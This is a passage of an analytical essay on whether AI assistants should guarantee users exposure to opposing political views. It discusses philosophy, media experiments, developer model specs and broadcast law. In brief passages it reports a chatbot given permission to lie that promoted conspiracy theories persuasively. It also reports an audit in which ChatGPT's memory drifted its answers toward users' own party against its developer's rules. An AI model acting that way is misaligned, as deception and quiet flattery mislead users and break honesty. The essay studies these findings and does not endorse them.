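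The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced epistemic paternalism in 1991 with the example of a trial judge who, as *Science Communication Paternalism and Spillovers* (2025) explains, withholds some of the available evidence from the jury. This breaks the otherwise plausible norm that, from a purely epistemic point of view, whoever controls the evidence should provide all the relevant evidence they can with negligible effort or expense. Goldman argued that the norm has exceptions because jurors who hear about a defendant's past crimes, for example, may give them too much weight and reach the wrong verdict.

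An exposure floor follows the norm because it adds evidence, whereas Goldman's example involves withholding it. An assistant that argues only for less immigration breaks the norm, but if the neighbour asked for that, they consented, so it isn't paternalistic. Inferred personalization is the hardest to defend. The assistant may leave out evidence without the neighbour's knowledge, and if the purpose is to please them, the company can't even say that it was trying to make their beliefs more accurate.

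*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends epistemic paternalism more broadly, arguing that it is sometimes justified because people are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning. They see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids but not why they should do so themselves, so they are unlikely to ask for help.

Overconfidence is equally a reason to distrust the people who interfere. A developer's staff are as likely as anyone to overrate their own judgement about which questions are contested and which replies deserve a hearing. Courts limit the same risk with public rules of evidence and lawyers who can object to a judge's ruling, but nobody can object to a developer's hidden instruction. A juror's mistake can also send an innocent person to prison, whereas a private opinion about immigration does no such harm to others.

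Critics also ask why more accurate beliefs should outweigh a person's wish to be left alone. A nurse who has thought about abortion for thirty years may resent an assistant that adds the standard counterarguments to every answer. Two extra sentences are easy to skip, but they imply that the nurse has never considered the matter.

Interference of this kind is easiest to defend when it adds information instead of removing it, users know about it and can easily ignore it, and there is good evidence that it leaves people better informed. A one-line note that economists disagree about a wage study could meet those conditions, but a compulsory essay arguing the opposing view would need much stronger evidence.

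### Consumers and citizens

Sunstein's older argument tries to avoid the charge of paternalism by appealing to what citizens owe one another. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) criticizes consumer sovereignty, the ideal that people should be able to get whatever they want. That is a good rule for most products, but a democracy also needs people to encounter topics and opinions they would not have chosen, and to share enough experiences to understand one another. Sunstein's model is the American legal doctrine that keeps streets and parks open to speakers. Someone walking to work may pass a protest they would rather avoid and learn what other citizens are angry about.

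On this view, freedom depends on the conditions in which people form their preferences as well as their ability to satisfy them. Herschbach's (2009) review of *Republic.com 2.0* quotes Sunstein as requiring enough information and "an appropriately wide and diverse range of options". People may also choose differently as consumers and as citizens. Someone who watches mostly game shows can vote for public funding of serious news without contradicting themselves. Similarly, the first neighbour might enjoy an agreeable assistant but support a rule that everyone's assistant should present both sides.

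In a talk about his book *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein (2007) uses an experiment in Colorado to show what happens without unchosen encounters. Researchers brought liberals together in Boulder and conservatives together in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action. In anonymous statements afterwards, both groups were more extreme than before and their members agreed with each other more. Sunstein gives three explanations: people in a like-minded group hear more arguments for their side, grow confident when others agree, and want to look suitably committed. An assistant can supply the arguments and the agreement, but someone using it alone has no group to impress, so the effect may be weaker.

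Evidence that personalized feeds polarize people only slightly does not refute the civic argument. Sunstein (2018) says the central claims of *#Republic* are about ideals, not about how people behave. But an ideal of citizenship doesn't show how much harm a particular assistant does, which limits the argument's use against stance setting.

Liberals have several answers. Dan Hunter (2002), in *Philippic.com*, denied that filtering would differ much from the choices readers had always made among newspapers and magazines, and dismissed perfect filtering as practically science fiction. The second claim is weaker now that an assistant can write every answer to suit one person. Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, objected that common experience also comes from everyday life. The two neighbours, for example, share a street, a school and a bus service even if their assistants tell them different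 things about immigration.

A more basic liberal answer is that citizens should hear one another, but no one may force them to. People have a civic duty to inform themselves before they vote, yet free countries don't test their knowledge before letting them vote. Whoever enforced a duty to listen would gain the power over opinion that user choice was meant to disperse. A majority may want rules that protect them from their own habits as consumers, but those rules would also bind people who never wanted that protection.

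*Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a response to an essay by Sunstein, describes the essay as holding that a democratic government may, and sometimes must, intervene in how citizens form their preferences. Sunstein's books on the internet are more cautious. *Democracy and the Internet* favours voluntary measures over public ones, and *#Republic* says that government should not force people to see what they wish to avoid. Sunstein also sees value in groups of like-minded people, as long as they don't shut out competing views for long, because positions that a wider public would silence can develop there. Someone with an unpopular opinion could use an assistant in the same way, to work out the best version of it before taking it to people who disagree.

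## Whether hearing opposing views changes minds

Sunstein and his liberal critics disagree about whether anyone may make people listen to the other side, but both mostly assume that listening does some good. The case for an exposure floor depends on that assumption. A floor wastes people's time if opposing arguments don't change their views, and worsens division if the arguments push them further from the other side.

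### Mill's reasons for hearing opponents

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic defence of hearing opposing views. Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true, in which case people who never hear it remain mistaken. If it is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the truth as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Most often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth and needs the other to supply the rest.

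In the second case, people can benefit without changing their minds. The first neighbour could hear the best argument for more immigration, reject it and still understand their own position better. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Experiments that measure only whether opinions changed therefore miss one of the benefits he had in mind.

Mill also thought people need to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers, who add a refutation.

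In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should hear opposing views from those who actually believe them, not only from their own teachers. An AI assistant has trouble meeting this demand. It can argue for more immigration in one chat and for less in the next, and even if it can have beliefs, it can hardly believe both positions. The problem looks worse when a partisan assistant is required to present some opposing views. If a user has told the assistant to argue for less immigration, its summary of the case for more comes from the user's own side, as it would from the teachers Mill distrusted.

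But an assistant might still serve the purpose of Mill's demand that people hear arguments from those who believe them. Believers know the strongest form of their case and want to present it, whereas opponents tend to weaken it. Where an important truth has no living opponents, Mill himself recommended imagining some and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Developers could test an assistant's advocacy with what the economist Bryan Caplan calls an ideological Turing test, which checks whether supporters of a view can tell an outsider's statement of their case from a fellow supporter's. An assistant that passed would meet most of Mill's demand, but it still couldn't show the first neighbour that a sensible person down the street holds the opposing view.

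Mill conceded that debate often hardens committed partisans instead of converting them, because they reject a truth more fiercely when their opponents proclaim it. He thought debate mainly benefits calmer bystanders, who are not present when someone chats privately with an AI.

### Three experiments with opposing media

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known field experiment that seems to support Mill's concession. In late 2017, the team surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day, the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media outlets and non-profit groups on the other side. Weekly quizzes checked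 whether people had read them.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who didn't. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, a change that could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. But estimates of this kind attribute the whole effect of the offer to the people who complied with it:

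effect on people who complied = effect of the offer / share who complied

Only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the treated group complied fully, and dividing the small effect of 0.12 by that share gives about 0.7. The larger figure is therefore mostly the same effect attributed to fewer people, and is not separate evidence that closer reading pushed anyone further away.

In early 2018, Levy invited Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2020). About half subscribed to at least one, without being paid to. Among the 17,635 people who answered a second survey two months later, the slant of the outlets they were offered had no detectable effect on their political opinions, but it did affect their feelings about the parties. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the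 gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other one was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered outlets from the opposing side than among those offered outlets from their own. By comparison, Levy estimates that this gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees among Americans between 1996 and 2016, depending on the sample.

That effect is small, but it came from a single click. Facebook's algorithm also limited the exposure that followed, showing people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from like-minded ones.

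Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested much more exposure to opposing views. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN. They paid a randomly chosen group of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020, provided they passed quizzes on what they had seen. The study included 763 people, and the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

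The paid viewers learned things Fox had barely covered. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that they were 6 points more likely than the others to believe other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a warmth scale, and more of them doubted that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. But they remained conservative, their attitudes to race, policing and climate change hardly changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and, according to Lempinen, to their old opinions. Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive.

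### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Bail and colleagues' Twitter study measured general political outlook with ten policy questions, and none of the three experiments found a shift in general outlook toward the other side. The CNN study found its clearest changes in beliefs about specific events, which the Twitter study didn't measure. Levy found a change in affective polarization but not in opinions.

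The material also differed, since a politician's tweet is often a bare assertion aimed at supporters, while an hour of television news has time for facts and explanation. Bail and colleagues point out that political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters, so their messages may have been especially irritating. They could not identify what caused the shift among Republicans, and they note that two other studies failed to reproduce earlier reports of people believing factual errors more strongly after a correction. Backfire is therefore possible but unlikely to be the usual result.

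The studies also differ in whether opposing content replaced any of what people usually saw. The Fox viewers watched CNN partly in place of Fox, so they got less of their usual slant as well as more of the opposite one. Bail's participants received opposing tweets on top of everything they already read. An exposure floor works like the added tweets, since it adds a passage to an answer that otherwise takes the user's side.

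### Talking with someone from the other party

Conversation can change feelings much more than news does. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. All 478 people in the first experiment talked about their idea of a perfect day, but only some, chosen at random, knew that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew came away 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters, enough to reverse two decades of growing dislike, but the effect had disappeared three months later.

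In a second experiment with 338 people, some pairs explained what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other one. These conversations had no detectable effect on warmth, and people who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to. The conversations that increased warmth contained little political argument, so they are evidence for the value of meeting opponents rather than hearing their views, and an assistant can't offer that kind of meeting.

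In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026) had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts by video. Participants had more to learn from supporters of the other party than from their own side, but found it harder to learn from them because they didn't trust what their opponents knew. Recordings showed that conversations within and across parties were very similar in content and tone. Participants did come to dislike the other party less, and in this experiment the improvement lasted at least three months.

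An AI can also mediate between people who disagree. In a 2024 experiment at Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a model read small groups' opinions on divisive questions, draft a statement for each group as a whole, and revise it after members criticized it. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. Unlike a private assistant, the model could use objections from people on both sides.

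### What happens when an AI makes the opposing case

The strongest evidence that opposing arguments can change minds comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had them describe it and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Two months after the first experiment, belief had not risen again.

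That model is long out of date, and the experiments did not show why it succeeded. People might have trusted a machine, enjoyed a patient conversation or responded to the evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the possible causes by removing them one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or replaced the whole conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. In that condition the AI still told people that the theory was false, so it is a fairly direct test of whether contradiction alone changes minds.

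The researchers chose sample sizes that could detect a halving of the effect, so some of the other changes may have weakened it by less than that without being detected. Still, the success of a single message is encouraging for supporters of a floor, which would probably take that form. However, the message in the study responded to reasons the participant had just written down, which a standard paragraph of counterarguments would not do.

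False evidence also persuades people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against. People found the chatbot that promoted the theory more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought their belief below where it had started. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

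The conspiracy theories in these experiments were factual claims, and nearly all were false. Chatbots have had smaller effects on political preferences, which have no factually correct answer. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' large persuasion study, mentioned earlier, found that models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

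### When people distrust the source

If Nguyen's distinction is right, opposing information will help people in epistemic bubbles but not people in echo chambers, who distrust its source. Such distrust can stop even a careful reasoner from learning. Suppose the second neighbour shows the first a study that finds no wage losses. If the first neighbour thinks economists would report no losses whether or not there were any, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither this study nor ten more from the same economists should change the first neighbour's mind.

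Few people distrust a source so completely that they learn nothing from it. The Fox viewers had a low opinion of CNN and had heard Trump attack it for years, yet they learned from it. They were in a bubble, because Fox had not told them much of what they heard on CNN, and also in something like an echo chamber, because they distrusted CNN. Their opinion of CNN did not improve over the month, so the echo chamber remained.

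Some of the distrust may come from lack of contact. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that partisans judge the other side's media by negative and inaccurate stereotypes of outlets they rarely see, so exposure that contradicts the stereotype can improve their opinion. The effect probably depends on what they see, since a Republican who turns on CNN during an election campaign may find much that fits the stereotype.

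An AI has an advantage with people who distrust journalists or scientists because many of them have no settled view of chatbots. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people with less trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds less, but Costello and colleagues still estimate that belief fell by roughly 7 to 14 points among those with minimal trust in AI. This advantage could disappear if political leaders discredit assistants by attacking AI companies as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants learned less from ChatGPT after reading that it was biased against their party, although in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not visibly weaken its effect.

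Nguyen thinks that where trust is missing, a person has to rebuild it before evidence can persuade. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and began to leave the movement after a Jewish fellow student invited Black to regular Shabbat dinners. Facts and arguments came later, from people Black had come to trust. An assistant does nothing comparable by adding a paragraph of opposing evidence, but it could choose sources the user has less reason to dismiss. If an organization that campaigns for less immigration accepts that average wage losses are small, that should carry more weight with the first neighbour than the same statement from an employers' federation.

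### Fantl's case for not engaging

Even if opposing arguments can change minds, it doesn't follow that people should let them. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people often have no obligation to engage open-mindedly with arguments against what they know. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can know something without being able to find the flaw in an argument against it. Most people can't say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's ancient argument that nothing moves, but they know that things move.
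2. Someone who knows that a conclusion is false also knows that the argument for it is misleading.
3. Being open-minded toward an argument means being willing to change one's mind if each step seems plausible and no flaw turns up.
4. So people should not be open-minded toward arguments against what they know, because a clever argument could talk them out of the truth.

Fantl thinks that engaging closed-mindedly is a poor alternative, because it can mislead an opponent who expects a fair hearing, and that it is often better not to engage at all.

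The experiments with conspiracy theories give this argument some support. People who were unsure about a false theory believed it more after hearing a persuasive case for it. An assistant that added "the other side" to every answer about moon landings or vaccines could have the same effect. This is a good reason not to apply exposure floors to settled facts.

Fantl's argument is weaker on contested questions because it justifies dismissing opposing views only when a person knows the answer. Informed and reasonable people disagree about how many immigrants to admit, for example, so few can claim to know. But an assistant that agrees with them can easily make them feel that they do, without providing any real evidence. People whose information has been most one-sided may therefore feel most entitled to dismiss the other side.

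Knowledge is also easier to lose than the argument implies. Gilbert Harman, responding to a related puzzle from Saul Kripke, pointed out that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Someone who knew that a study was sound no longer knows it after hearing a credible report that its data were faked. They can't dismiss the report on the grounds that they used to know the study was sound.

Finally, people can listen to an argument without being willing to change their minds. They may want to understand their opponents or, as in Mill's second case, to grasp their own view better. Fantl's worry about misleading an opponent doesn't arise with an assistant, because a user who asks for the best case against their view deceives nobody, even if they have no intention of accepting it.

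### Which kinds of exposure have support

The evidence favours exposure that gives people accurate reasons, preferably from a source they don't already dismiss. Accuracy has to be a separate requirement because false arguments can also persuade. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, the share of its claims for conspiracy theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. The instruction thus gave arguments against the theories an advantage they had lacked when the chatbot was free to lie. But the 4.6-point rise shows that mostly accurate claims can still mislead when the selection is one-sided.

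There is little to recommend contradicting users without giving reasons. An assistant that ends an answer with "many people disagree" doesn't explain why they disagree. Slogans from opposing politicians, like many of the tweets in Bail's experiment, may be worse than showing no opposing views at all. Political debate between supporters of different parties doesn't reliably reduce their dislike of each other, although friendly contact can reduce it for a time.

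Hearing opposing views once may not be enough to change minds for long. The effects of a month of watching CNN seem to have faded once people returned to Fox, which Broockman and Kalla think constantly replenishes its viewers' partisan beliefs. The conspiracy believers' new doubts lasted at least two months, perhaps because nobody was giving the believers new reasons to believe every day. An assistant that argues for the user's side every day would resemble Fox in this respect, so a single opposing passage at the start of a month would probably achieve little.

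Suppose the second neighbour has asked for an assistant that favours more immigration, and asks it how immigration affects wages. If the assistant added only that critics think immigration lowers wages, it would be contradicting the neighbour without giving any evidence. It would do better to explain that wage losses are more likely when newcomers are low-skilled, that earlier immigrants seem to lose more than people born in the country, and that economists who support immigration accept both findings where the data are good. This would take two or three sentences, and a critic of immigration should be able to recognize it as part of their own case.

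## Should exposure to opposing views be guaranteed?

An assistant with an exposure floor would give the second neighbour those two or three sentences about wages even if the neighbour didn't want them, while one with an overridable default would leave them out on request. The large AI companies have mostly chosen defaults, and how easily these can be overridden depends on the details of each company's rules.

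### The rules developers have now

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them and how. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) kept control of the top two levels. Below them are levels for developers who build on its models, for users, and for what it calls guidelines. Hints, including a user's tone or past conversations, can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule.

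Objectivity is a user-level rule. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. It should give the strongest arguments for each significant position, with more attention to positions that have wider acceptance and better evidence. Under a companion rule, the model should argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks.

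The Spec therefore treats the same slant differently depending on whether the user asked for it. If the first neighbour writes "make the case for less immigration", the model should do so. If the neighbour has only grumbled about immigration in earlier chats and now asks about wages, the model should still answer objectively. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are "anchors for trust and predictability" that shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". When users explicitly ask for a slant, they can see that the model's answer has changed.

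OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then, and announced the 29 October 2026 version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can still request a perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with its predecessor and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

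The new version includes more guidance on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, the model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them. It should not turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. A neighbour who asks on Monday for a one-sided case to use in a debate should therefore still get a balanced answer when they ask about wages on Thursday.

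These rules leave gaps because a user's protection depends on which product they use. The 2025 Spec lets a developer give an app a political stance, such as opposing affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the app's users may not know about it. OpenAI promises more for ChatGPT itself, saying that personalization should never override objectivity and that it won't intentionally use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

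OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. The Princeton audit, which began two days after the October update, found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly toward the user's party, the kind of drift that the objectivity rule exists to prevent. Objectivity had been a user-level rule for at least a year by then, so the drift is harder to attribute to training lagging behind a new rule.

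*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to test its models against the Spec. OpenAI's earlier test of political bias, in October 2025, included immigration prompts from both sides. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* quotes one that begins "Our country is being invaded", which OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to endorse. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, and the article points out that this model had also learned from opinionated text.

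### Claude, Grok and other assistants

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two documents prescribe similar behaviour on contested questions. The constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people across political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly rather than present a settled fact as open for the sake of balance.

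Under the constitution, Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly because an assistant that talks to so many people could change a whole society by nudging each of them toward its own views. But arguing one side at a user's request doesn't count as dishonest, so the first neighbour could get a one-sided essay from Claude too.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) shows that a model can be even-handed without often exposing users to opposing views. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and had a model compare the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides alike in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, but Opus acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 28%. An assistant can score well on even-handedness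 by writing equally good partisan essays for users on opposite sides, even if neither user sees the other side's arguments. These models are now old, but the two scores would measure different things in any model.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app also call for a range of views on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to explain both sides of a contentious issue. xAI came closest to guaranteeing exposure to opposing views. Instructions it published for Grok in 2025 allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and take a non-partisan view instead, but did not require it to present the other side.

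### Six designs, from strictest to loosest

A developer or legislature that wanted to go further, or less far, could choose among at least six designs, which the table compares. False balance means presenting a weak position as if it had as much support as a strong one. The last column shows how much reason a design gives people to switch to an assistant without it. The ratings are judgements based on experiments with other kinds of exposure.

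| Design | Likely effect on belief | Cost to autonomy | Risk of false balance | Who selects the opposing view | Annoyance | Reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing arguments in every answer | Small to moderate | High | High | Developer | High | Strong |
| Floor on facts only | Moderate on facts, small on values | Low | Low | Developer, guided by research | Low | Weak |
| Floor on elections and similar topics | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Developer or the candidates | Low for most of the year | Moderate |
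| Balanced default | Moderate for those who keep it | Low | Moderate | Developer, until the user objects | Low | Weak |
| Periodic reminders | Small | Low | Low | User | Depends on frequency | Weak |
| Label with the other side one click away | Small | Very low | Low | Developer, if the user clicks | Very low | Very weak |

Suppose the first neighbour is writing a letter to a local newspaper and asks the assistant for three reasons to admit fewer immigrants. Under the strictest design, the assistant gives three reasons and then the case for admitting more. When the neighbour asks for a shorter version, the assistant includes the opposing case again. People writing such letters generally know that another side exists, and by the third draft most of them would skip the opposing case.

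The assistant would also have to recognize contested questions, and because most questions aren't contested, even a low error rate would matter. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are contested, and the assistant identifies 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It would then add opposing arguments to 45 answers that should have them and to about 48 that shouldn't. Some of these unneeded additions would merely be odd, but others would present settled matters, such as the safety of vaccines, as open questions.

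There is usually more than one opposing view. A hospital manager who wants more foreign nurses but fewer unskilled workers disagrees both with people who want more immigration overall and with people who want less. Whoever presents the opposing view to a user decides which one the user hears. A weak version of it could leave the user more confident than hearing no opposing view would, because it suggests that the other side has no better argument.

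A minimum standard for facts would let the assistant write a letter that argues only for less immigration, but the evidence would be the same for every user. If the letter mentioned wages, the assistant would have to report the small average loss and could not present the largest estimate as typical. This requirement is the most important part of the standard because a ban on false statements would have allowed the selective answer about wages in the earlier example. The standard would limit users' autonomy only slightly, since people who ask for one side's arguments seldom want to be wrong about the numbers.

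Such a floor on facts would be stricter than the 2025 Model Spec, at least on paper. The Spec treats honesty as a user-level rule, so an explicit instruction can override it. In its harmless example, a satirist asks for invented government statistics. The floor would need an exception for fiction, which could depend on whether the user is likely to take the answer as true. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This comes close to a floor on facts when the false claim is in the user's own question.

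A floor is easier to justify for elections than for most subjects because a vote affects other people, so the justification need not be paternalistic. The opposing view is also easier to find. If the neighbour asks in October which Senate candidate would reduce immigration, the assistant can answer and then quote the rival candidates' own statements. But it is hard to decide which questions count as election questions. In March the same neighbour might ask whether immigration lowers wages, and the answer could influence their vote just as much. A floor that covered every topic relevant to an election would cover nearly all of politics.

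A balanced default gives both neighbours the evidence and the main arguments until one of them asks for something else. People often leave default settings alone, so it could reach many users who would never seek out the other side. It doesn't help a neighbour who turns it off, and it works only if the system doesn't turn it off without being asked, so OpenAI's rule against silent drift is at least as important as the default itself. If the default returns with each new conversation, a committed partisan has to keep turning it off, which a permanent account setting would avoid, but one impatient request can't shape a year of answers.

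Another way to deal with the same problem is to remind users of their settings periodically. Once a month the assistant might write, "In May you asked for answers that favour less immigration. Do you want to keep this setting?" New York already requires similar notices from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. They must tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and California has a similar rule for users known to be children. Reminding people of a slant may not change their beliefs, since the warning banner tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust but not certainty. Asking the neighbour to rate the strength of the other side's case might work better, since a similar exercise reduced bias among the students Brenner and colleagues studied.

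The least strict design labels an answer as "written to favour less immigration, at your request" and adds a button for the other side. The button could show the answer the second neighbour would get to the same question. This might reduce epistemic fragmentation more than belief reinforcement, because anyone could read the other answer, even if few people did on a given day.

Labels are harder to apply to inferred personalization, because the system would have to detect that it had slanted the answer. A button that shows an answer generated without personal information avoids this problem. It would also serve an aim that KIberblick finds in the new Model Spec, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

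### When people can leave

A strict rule changes who uses the assistant as well as what it tells them. Suppose an assistant without a floor moves its users 2 points toward their own side on a 100-point scale, and a floor would halve this to 1 point. Suppose also that a share *q* of users dislike the floor and move to a partisan assistant that shifts them by 4 points. The average shift is then

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 4 = 1 + 3*q*.

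This is less than the original 2 points only if *q* is below one third. If more than a third of people leave, the floor increases average belief reinforcement. Even if fewer leave, it increases reinforcement for those who do, and they are likely to be the people its designers most wanted to reach.

Nobody has measured *q*. The survey by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford suggests that a balanced default would drive few people away, since Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. A persistent floor might be less popular, because Naveed and Fain's participants were least satisfied with the version that judged claims on their merits and disagreed where appropriate. A company could also lose users of any political view who dislike being interrupted.

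### Floors imposed by law

If OpenAI guaranteed a minimum exposure to opposing views, a user could avoid it by switching to Grok or downloading an open-weight model. A law requiring that minimum would remove most of these alternatives. It would also let public officials decide which questions are contested and what counts as an opposing view, so it needs a stronger justification than a company's rule does.

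The closest American precedent is the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949. It required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Stations did not have to balance every programme or give each side equal time, as long as their output as a whole was fair. An equivalent rule would require an assistant to present the other side at some point, a much weaker duty than presenting it in every answer.

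The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine, along with a related rule on personal attacks, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had carried an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, and refused to give Cook free time to reply. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. It held that the government could therefore make licence holders share their frequencies, because the public's right to hear a range of views outweighed the broadcaster's right to exclude them.

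The Court reached the opposite result for newspapers five years later in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. Florida law gave political candidates the right to a free reply in any newspaper that attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his reply. The Court unanimously struck down the law. It held that the government could not take over an editor's decision about what to print, and warned that editors might avoid controversy to escape the cost of printing replies.

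Assistants are more like newspapers than broadcasters in the respect that decided *Red Lion*, because no physical limit restricts their number and nobody needs a licence to offer one. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, but the Court considered a similar argument about newspaper monopolies in *Tornillo* and still refused to let the state require newspapers to print replies.

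Two uncertainties make it hard to apply these cases to AI. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a state may not override a platform's choices about what to show just to achieve a better balance of opinion. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and an assistant that infers its slant from a user's history somewhat resembles those feeds. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is its developer's speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. A law requiring only a factual label would be easier to defend, because US courts give governments more room to require plain factual disclosures from businesses.

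The fairness doctrine's history gives a further reason for caution. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, because staying silent was the easiest way to avoid complaints. It stopped enforcing the doctrine two years later. Radio stations then moved quickly into news and talk, as the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997, although the decline of music on AM radio may account for some of that shift. An AI company with a legal duty to balance its answers could similarly avoid complaints by having its assistant refuse to discuss immigration.

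European law gives the state a larger role in protecting media diversity. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Moldova could revoke the licence of a television channel that had repeatedly broadcast one-sided news. British broadcasters must treat politics with "due impartiality", which depends on the subject and doesn't mean giving every view equal time. None of these rules covers private conversations with an AI assistant.

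European lawyers call balance within one outlet internal pluralism and variety across outlets external pluralism. Requiring a minimum of opposing views would impose internal pluralism on each assistant. A market with a left-wing assistant, a right-wing one and several in between would offer external pluralism. External pluralism works less well for assistants than for newspapers, because assistants' answers are private.

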